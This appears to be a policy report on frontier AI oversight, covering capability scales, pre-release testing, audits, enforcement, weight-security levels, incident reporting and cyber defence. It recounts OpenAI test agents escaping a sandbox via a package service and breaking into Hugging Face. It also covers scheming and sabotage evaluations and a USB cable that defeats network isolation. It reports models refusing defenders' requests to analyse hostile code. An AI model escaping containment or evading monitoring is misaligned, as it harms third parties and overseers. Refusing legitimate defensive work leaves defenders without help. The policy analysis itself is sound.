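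The idea comes from two older systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by whether the consequences of an accident could reach beyond the site, across the site, or only the immediate area. Analysts compare the amount of radioactive material in a building with published thresholds and estimate the consequences as if nothing held the material back. For laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels. The right level depends on the work planned and on how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Level 2 calls for restricted access, and for ventilated cabinets when the work could create an infectious spray. At level 4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the pathogen inside a sealed cabinet.

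The equivalent for AI would be to test what a model can do after its developer has removed its tendency to refuse, and then prescribe safeguards to match its abilities. An invented scale for hacking ability might look like this.

| Level | What the model does in tests, with refusals removed | Safeguards that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds flaws that free tools also find | Ordinary company security |
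| 2 | Writes working attacks on flaws that a tester points out | Filters on public use, and monitoring of the company's own use |
| 3 | Takes over a defended test network without help | Approved users only, and weights kept in an isolated facility |

A scale like this replaces the question of whether a model is "safe" with narrower questions that testers can answer. It would be harder to apply than the nuclear categories, which cover materials an inspector can weigh, such as plutonium. A model's level can also rise after release because users write better instructions or give it new tools, so the agencies would have to grade it again from time to time. Loss of control fits the scale least well because it depends on a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

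The advocacy group ARI (2026) instead focused its August blueprint on the safety framework that each developer writes. The federal government would set binding standards for these frameworks and revise the standards periodically, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and outside expertise. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues for this on the grounds that over the past year developers have backslid on commitments and, allegedly, reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves. ARI's approach would probably be quicker to start because the company frameworks already exist, but Kelly's scale would make it easier to compare models from different companies.

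### Testing before release

Somebody has to test a model before it can be placed in a level. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes compulsory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release to the public. Sexton cites precedent, since the United States already regulates other products that affect health and safety before people can buy them. Sexton concedes that the worst outcomes, such as a biological weapon developed with AI, are still theoretical, but adds that the abilities already exist, especially in hacking.

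A vetting body would need the kind of access that developers already give outside testers voluntarily. Developers usually let testers use the model through a private connection and keep the weights on their own servers. Testing often starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The assessors included the American and British government institutes and three private groups (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular). For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long unsupervised tasks, deception, evasion of oversight, planning of laboratory work, and hacking. In OpenAI's open-ended arrangements, the outside teams use their own methods.

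Testers can begin well before launch by using a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Further training can add abilities or weaken refusals, so they need to repeat the important tests on the final version. They also need a copy of the model that refuses fewer requests.

The time allowed for testing is usually negotiated, and outside evaluators who once had five weeks can now have five days. OpenAI's plan for a federal framework would set a deadline for the government's testers. In *Markup: Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the testers could not block a release and that a company could ship its model once the deadline had passed. If the testing centre had too few staff to finish in time, the company could release the model just as it could after a favourable result.

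The proposals differ most over what should happen when a model fails a test. Under voluntary arrangements, a failure has no automatic consequences. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the British research centre GovAI, treats testing before release as a way to inform decisions about release conditions and safeguard design. A company that learns its model is skilled at hacking may restrict it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It may also add filters, or release the model anyway.

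A bill by two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and submit information about a model before deploying it. Developers that fail to do so would be fined at least $1 million a day, MeriTalk reports. The fine gives companies a strong reason to take part, but it does not settle what happens to a model that performs badly in testing. In September, Senate negotiators working on another bill wanted the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

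Legislators also disagree about who should do the testing. An earlier Senate outline, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, listed four candidates: a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, and a new agency. The Department of Energy runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and already handles nuclear secrets, so its staff can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. But Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicts that civil liberties groups and industry will both question why an energy department should approve software.

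Even a well-run test cannot show that a model is safe. Suppose testers make 500 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 500 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^500, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out only success rates above about 0.6%. A model that received a million similar requests might still answer 6,000 of them. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so this calculation is too optimistic.

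A test result also depends on the conditions of the test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its studies, includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The entry is dated 9 July 2026. A week later, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in which Sol had taken part. Testing one model on its own would not have reproduced the cooperation between agents in that attack.

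Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Continuous testing could catch abilities that appear after release. It would need permanent staff and access, which also distinguish embedded examiners from visiting ones.

### Independent audits and embedded examiners

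A test examines a model, while an audit examines the company to check whether the safeguards it describes exist and work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. It grades audits on four levels of assurance, rising from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

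METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk that its own models will contribute to a catastrophe, are among the best-documented examples so far. The first report was a pilot in 2025, which put the risk of sabotage by two Anthropic models at very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read a version from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March, and explained in an appendix how its review had changed. METR found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places.

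METR also tried the method on several companies at once, in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026 that assessed the risk from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is an easy way to address secrecy, because readers can learn whether a deleted passage mattered without seeing it.

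Redactions can affect how strong a developer's safeguards appear. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October 2026, and examples withheld from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, from very low to low in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that "low" was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

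Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR's agreement with the rating also depends on limits that the next model may not have, so it may not apply to that model.

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and the company compared them to resident examiners in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information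 and ask for a delay.

OpenAI's arrangement brings in a wider range of expertise. Anthropic's appears to give outside examiners more freedom to pursue a problem, since an agreed scope lets the company influence their questions. Both companies chose their own examiners and could presumably end the arrangement. METR works at both, so a weakness in its methods could affect two of the industry's most important assessments.

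Kelly's framework would give federal examiners a legal right of access, so they would not depend on an invitation. A team of examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. Kelly compares them to the staff the Pentagon stations in its contractors' factories. Their remit would be limited to national security and would exclude content moderation and business decisions. The framework does not specify whether their findings would become public. If the findings stayed private, they could be less useful than METR's to readers outside government.

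California's legislators have considered two ways to regulate private auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. In its early form, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would have encouraged companies to seek an audit, but also to look for a lenient certifier. Under AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, auditors of AI systems would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. This would make lenient auditors easier to identify, but it would not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

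The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require every "very large" frontier developer to retain an independent verifier, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The verifier would have access to unredacted material and would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A federal under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers. Because developers would still hire their own verifiers, the verifiers' independence would depend largely on how readily the under secretary withdrew licences.

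### Enforcement

An audit that finds a serious fault has no effect unless somebody can act on it. The easiest way for a government to act is through its own contracts. Under Kelly's framework, AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment. Contractors would also have to disclose known risks, the limits of their tests and significant incidents. A government can set these conditions as a customer, without creating a regulator, but they bind only companies that want the work. Kelly estimates that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million on bringing in commercial AI in 2025, which is modest when a single leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop.

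Fines can apply even to companies that do not sell to the government. The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that opted in could enforce it. One violation lasting 30 days would cost at most $30 million, which a developer in a close race might accept. The threat becomes serious if officials can count many violations at once, or if the breach also exposes the company to lawsuits.

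Liability works through those lawsuits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on 7 October a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Kelly wants civil liability and penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. The framework also criticizes legal protections for makers of conventional weapons, which it says can shield AI companies even from claims over risks those companies should have anticipated.

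Having to pay compensation for harm gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand every model. But a claimant must connect the harm to the model, which is difficult when a criminal has combined the model with other tools. *The FRONTIER Act*, in the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, excludes harm from a model combined with other software from its definition of catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute". A catastrophe could also cost far more than any developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the events that worry legislators most.

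A duty of care can apply before anyone suffers harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company would have to show that it had been careful, most naturally through audit reports, even if the secretary had not shown that a particular model was dangerous.

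The power to stop a release is the strongest tool and needs the clearest legal basis. When the White House was considering a review system in May, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found it unclear what authority would let the president make companies submit to vetting, and proposed a voluntary system instead. An article in Lawfare also supports voluntary testing and cites Mythos, which Anthropic shared with the government though no law required it. Voluntary testing can work with a willing company, but it is hard for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

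Enforcement also depends on how many authorities may act. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) supports a single federal law of that kind, arguing that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The coalition behind the September letter to the Senate opposes this. A single rulebook would be simpler for developers, but if the federal agency proved timid or short of staff, no state could step in.

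### One model through the whole chain

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron in a country that has adopted all of these measures, including the three hacking levels in the table above. Halfway through training, the company's engineers test a checkpoint and find that it can write working attacks, so they provisionally place Heron at level 2. The public scale specifies which evidence counts. Without the scale, the company would set its own threshold and could move it when Heron came close.

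Level 2 requires monitoring of internal use, so the engineers have to switch it on before colleagues can use Heron to write code. The embedded examiner checks the logs and finds one team without monitoring. The company's safety chief orders that team to stop. Without the examiner, outsiders might not see Heron until shortly before launch, and an accident like the one in July could happen before then.

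Eight weeks before the planned launch, the government's testers receive a checkpoint of Heron and a copy that does not refuse requests. They give Heron better tools than the company had used, and it takes over a defended test network. They repeat the test on the final version and get the same result. The testing agency, which decides the final grade, moves Heron to level 3. If the company's own result had been final, Heron would have gone on public sale with safeguards meant for a weaker model.

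Under the new grade, Heron can still be used, but only by approved users, and the company must keep the weights in an isolated facility. The company reports that it has done both. An auditor then visits the facility and discovers that 40 contractors still have working passwords. No test of Heron's abilities would have revealed this, so without the audit the contractors would have kept their access.

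The auditor reports the fault, and an official with the power to block a release decides what to do about it. The official withholds permission until the company has cancelled the passwords. The company can appeal the decision in court. In a country where officials cannot block a release, the official could ask for a delay, but the company could launch on schedule and treat any later fine as a cost of business.

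Six months after release, an approved customer finds a way to make Heron attack several networks at once. The testing agency retests the model and tightens the conditions for approved users. If the law had required only one test before launch, Heron's grade would now be out of date.

### Objections and replies

Critics of binding standards mainly doubt that anyone can measure what the standards refer to. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are exposing the limits of today's testing systems, and Khan observes that some of the test methods OpenAI's plan relies on do not exist yet. In June 2026, the government acted without an agreed test when it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, citing national security. The model had launched days earlier. Anthropic replied that rival models could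 do the same things and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, concludes that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute.

The dispute supports public standards as much as it counts against them, since the government acted anyway and nobody outside could check its reasons. A standard can also allow for doubt by having officials put a model in the higher level when results conflict, much as nuclear analysts assume that nothing contains the material. That caution burdens legitimate users, including defenders like the Hugging Face staff whose requests American models refused. Some risks are also easier to test for than others. A hacking test has a clear outcome, because the model either enters the system or doesn't, but no comparable test shows whether a model would deceive its developer next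 year. Binding levels for hacking could therefore come first, with rules about monitoring and access covering loss of control until the tests improve.

Another worry is that auditors will go easy on the companies they depend on, such as the developers that hire them. Irregular's conflict-of-interest disclosure shows that one firm can both sell audits and help shape the case for them. ARI would start with government examiners and have accredited private verifiers assist them only once the market for verifiers is robust enough to resist undue influence from the companies under review. METR has avoided the most obvious conflict by relying on donations and declining payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

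The people best qualified to examine frontier models for a government are often people whom frontier companies want to hire, and an examiner who hopes for such a job may also be lenient. METR's October review is good evidence that an assessor can criticise a company that controls its access. But it is only one case, and the company had volunteered for scrutiny, so we can infer little from it about how a reluctant company would treat a critical auditor.

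The objection that vetting would cause delay draws on a comparison with drug regulation. A commentary in RFID Journal notes that drug approvals take years while new AI models arrive within months, so a review at the traditional pace would be out of date before it was finished. The commentary still supports mandatory vetting, with clear capability thresholds, realistic timelines and competent evaluators. It argues that vetting would help businesses that buy AI, which currently have to assume the developer has checked it. Thresholds would exempt most models, and embedded examiners and early checkpoints would let much of the work happen during training, when it need not delay the launch.

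Some tests will still finish late, and the law has to specify what happens when they do. If the company may launch once the deadline passes, as Khan says OpenAI's plan would allow, a shortage of testers could expose the public to a model that hasn't been fully tested. If the company has to wait, a weak agency could delay a useful product indefinitely and give foreign competitors more time. One compromise would let a small group of approved users have the model while the testers finish. The agency would have to publish a reason for extending its work beyond a fixed limit.

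## How would security, incident reporting and defence work?

Tests and audits help only while a developer controls its model. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, so a plan for AI safety also has to prevent theft. Some attacks and accidents will happen anyway, so the plan also needs ways to report them, limit the damage and fix the cause.

### Five levels of weight security

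The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND (2024) produced with the company now called Irregular. The team interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. The scale's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match those classes, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

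| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with a second factor, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal staff | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
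| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network, mathematical checks of key hardware, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte per second. An answer of a few kilobytes leaves at once, but copying the weights would take two million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and nearly free, while others expected it to fail and to get in the way of legitimate work.

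They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale, where some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder the most determined states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and the evidence is best for the routine measures at the bottom. When hackers broke into the password manager LastPass, for example, they started with a software flaw on an employee's personal computer that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Prompt updates would have closed that route. Heavy spending does not guarantee security, since attackers have breached several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme.

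A company can also lose its lead if someone steals the techniques that make its models better, even if its weights are secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to these techniques. They are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and a spy may need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen to learn one.

### What SL5 would require

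*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 specialists who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

Under the draft, work on the most sensitive models would happen on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in an enclave inside that network, in a single building, on computers that run only code tested and signed by staff. The enclave's link to the rest of the network would be physically too slow to carry the weights out, so large transfers would require encrypted drives. A company that trains one model across several sites might have to stop.

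The chips would have to decrypt data only inside themselves, so that an intruder who controlled the rest of the computer would see nothing useful. Current chips fall short because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack. Because chip design takes years, Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to approach manufacturers now. The buildings would follow the American standard for rooms that hold classified information, with shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. Staff with the most sensitive jobs would face interviews, close monitoring and restrictions after they leave, and nobody would enter the most secure areas alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

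This arrangement suits a model that a company uses for its own research, which is the main case it is meant for. According to RAND, protecting a model to the same standard while customers use it online would need further research. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

An isolated network might also have contained OpenAI's agents in July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that they got out through an internal service that fetched software packages from the public internet. Thiergart and colleagues count a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat and expect the same defences to help, but their first draft has no measures specific to misbehaving models. In a talk titled *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav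 and Nevo described a way around isolation: a $180 USB cable that takes over any computer it is plugged into and communicates by radio, so an attacker can control a machine with no network connection.

### Why companies may not buy it

Nevo, a co-author of the 2024 RAND report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo gives two reasons why companies will underinvest in security. First, a company bears only part of the harm if its model is stolen or secretly changed. For example, a back door that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not. As evidence, Nevo points out that Google DeepMind at the time planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause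 mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee.

Nevo proposes that the American government develop the tools and build the first facilities, starting with small pilots that run finished models but do not train them. The government would own the buildings and share their operation with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's laboratories. One objection is that taxpayers would be protecting the property of very rich companies. Public ownership partly answers this, and the government could also charge rent. The argument about rivals supports a different remedy, a legal minimum for security that applies to every developer. This would cost the public much less, but it could not supply chips or buildings that do not exist.

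Governments can also try to deter theft. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to decide internally how it would respond to a state that stole or sabotaged AI, and to announce enough of its plan to discourage an attempt. They admit that naming the most valuable assets could attract attackers. Deterrence also depends on knowing who was responsible. In July, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, even though no foreign agency was trying to cover its tracks.

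### What counts as an incident?

An incident-reporting rule must specify who reports to whom, how soon, and what the recipient does with the report. The hardest part is deciding which events must be reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly covers events that have already harmed people. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a compulsory US system that would also cover warning signs, as nuclear regulation does.

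| | SB 53 | Ortega's proposal | American nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument | Listed events, including faults in backup systems that harm nobody |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models; the public may also report | Providers of publicly released frontier systems | Plant operators |
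| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | A federal agency | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| What the recipient does | Reviews the report and may pass it on | Coordinates containment, investigates and orders changes | Investigates and can change the safety rules |

SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

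SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The third is a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a foreign spy agency copied an entire frontier model, SB 53 would therefore not require the developer to report it unless the theft led to death or injury.

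The Hugging Face attack fell outside the law for much the same reason. It injured nobody and did no damage on the scale of $1 billion. The only remaining ground is deception, and there the law makes an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is narrower than KQED suggests when it says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and deceiving OpenAI is a different behaviour. A lawyer could argue that the exception did not apply, but would then have to prove that the agents had deceived the company and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deleting the exception would not be enough to fix the law, because most accidents like this one would still fall below the thresholds for harm.

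In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the AI safety law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that it was still a strong law, but by September he called its failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026, *Trust but Verify*) argue that California's choices will affect AI regulation elsewhere, so other governments have reason to watch what it does next.

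### What happens to a report?

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports from developers. It may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they are exempt from the state's public records law. Its first anonymised annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law doesn't require the office to investigate or order changes, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. A developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

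One duty applies before anyone is harmed. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must regularly send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This could give the state early warning, but only of dangers the company has already recognised.

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. It might claim that the system cannot help someone without hacking expertise attack a power station. If an amateur then used the system to attack one, the claim would be false and the developer would have an incident to report. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain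 harms, which requires staff to make a difficult forecast during an emergency. A national security case would let them do most of that thinking in advance.

A developer could avoid having to report incidents by claiming very little. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require certain broad claims. The proposal does not specify how much an event must weaken a claim to be reportable, and developers would surely argue about that.

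It also covers only systems that the public can use, so the July attack would have fallen outside this definition too. Ortega mentions that developers could write similar cases for internal use. OpenAI might then have had to claim that its test environment kept agents off the internet. That claim would have proved false in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents using the internet, and the 24 hours would have begun about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The team would still have had to realise that what it saw contradicted the claim.

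The best evidence for compulsory reporting and investigation comes from older industries. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed its own inspectors at every American plant. After the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration raised the minimum flying experience for co-pilots to 1,500 hours. In both cases an investigation led to binding rules for the whole industry. But Ortega does not estimate how many accidents these rules prevented. The co-pilot rule also took four years, and an AI company would have replaced its models several times in that period.

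### Threat information

Governments know things about attackers that companies cannot find out. Electronic devices give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing. The researcher Van Eck published this discovery in 1985, but Lahav and Nevo said in a talk that many states had been exploiting it since the Second World War. China requires anyone with a presence in the country to report newly discovered software flaws to the government, and Lahav and Nevo said its state hackers then use them. National security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans its defences around published incidents will prepare for the wrong attackers.

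Officials have several reasons not to share what they know with AI companies. A warning may reveal how an agency obtained the information, and few people at AI companies have the security clearance to read it. An agency may also be using the flaw it would be warning about. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the *Washington Post* reported and RAND cites. The government has also withheld some of its technology for protecting hardware against tampering. Nevo recommends faster clearances for key staff and regular bulletins on attempts to steal or sabotage AI, with urgent ones when necessary.

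A company's report of a break-in could reveal its secrets to customers, rivals or people who want to sue, which is one reason California keeps incident reports confidential. But confidentiality prevents other developers from learning from the incidents unless the office that receives the reports passes on the technical details.

The July attack provides limited and mixed evidence on whether warnings work. After OpenAI published its account, Anthropic searched its own records, but Britain's AI Security Institute still began a test with internet access four days later. A warning is of little use unless someone who receives it is responsible for acting on it, so a plan for sharing information should name that person in each organisation.

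### Finding and repairing flaws with AI

Models that are good at hacking can also help defenders, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. The best evidence for this idea is that Mythos Preview found serious flaws that people and older tools had missed for years.

After someone finds a flaw in a piece of software, its maintainers must confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and publish it. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the repair. A powerful model speeds up the search for flaws more than these later steps, and it can add to the maintainers' work because someone has to examine every false alarm, such as the four in curl.

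The longest delays occur in installing repairs. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, broke into computers through flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2012. RAND reports that they had made $5.9 million by 2018. When RAND wrote, automated scans found known weaknesses in about 40% of websites. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they have exploited flaws in popular remote-access products within days of the repair's release. A burst of discoveries could therefore protect organisations that install repairs quickly but put slower ones in more danger for a while.

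Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, because a hospital or a power company has to evaluate and approve a change before making it to a critical system. So the number of flaws a programme finds is a poor measure of its success. A better target would be the share of affected machines repaired within, say, 30 days. A government could also pay for engineers to help organisations that have no security staff, which would probably help them more than a better model would.

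Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaw at once. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has a programme to translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Nevo wants DARPA to expand this work and its research on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. Gekker and colleagues also propose research on models that write safer code from the start. These methods are slower than fixing individual flaws, but a repaired program needs less attention afterwards.

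### The first hours

During the July attack, the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions, and Hugging Face stopped them on its own. According to KQED, this was days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. OpenAI could have halted the agents at the source, but it did not know it was involved, so nobody could tell Hugging Face what it was facing. A report filed within California's 15-day deadline could have arrived long after the intrusion ended.

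A response plan assigns the urgent jobs in advance. The developer is best placed to stop a test run or cut off a user, and it needs a named person with the authority to do so at night. The victim of an attack knows its systems best and has to decide what to shut down. Neither can easily warn everyone else who may be in danger, which is the strongest reason to involve the government. Ortega proposes named contacts at each company and at the agency, with a telephone line staffed around the clock. In an invented example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to workers at an electricity company. Six hours later it calls the agency, which warns the electricity company and gives the police what it knows about the attacker.

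Ortega cites two examples of officials containing a disaster. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the accident. The aviation agency already directed the country's air traffic, so it did not have to settle who was in charge. No agency has that kind of control over AI agents, and a phone line would not create it. At a minimum, a law would have to specify who may order a developer to shut a system down and how quickly the developer must comply.

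The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study rated response plans among the most cost-effective measures, which is plausible because a plan mainly needs to be written and practised. Rehearsals could also uncover problems that nobody thinks of in advance. Hugging Face, for example, learned during an emergency that American models would not analyse the hostile code. A company that had practised would have arranged access to a suitable model beforehand.

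### Research that companies would not fund

Companies have good reason to pay for research that improves their own products, but less reason to pay for tools they hope never to need or results their rivals can use for free. Nevo wants public money for chips that resist tampering and for laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware. The proposal also includes quarterly mock attacks on important AI systems by American intelligence agencies, using secret software flaws and physical break-ins. Some of these methods would be illegal or impractical for a commercial security firm.

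Knowledge of past cyber operations is scattered across case studies and company reports that describe events in different ways. Gekker and colleagues propose a shared database that records the same facts about each operation: the attackers' abilities and goals, the strength of the victim's defences, and the outcome. Researchers could then study which new abilities lead to more damage. Because every developer would benefit from the findings, each would prefer someone else to pay for the research.

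Other problems may need a scientific breakthrough. An attacker can plant harmful material in the data a company collects for training, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current method reliably detects this if the attacker is skilled. Their draft requires companies to quarantine outside data and invest in better detection. A public programme can support several approaches for longer than a single company, which might give up after a few expensive failures.

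Nuclear power offers a good precedent. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a research programme on fire safety, which led to new rules for plants in 1980. The regulator paid for the research and had the power to act on the results, whether or not operators were willing to adopt them.

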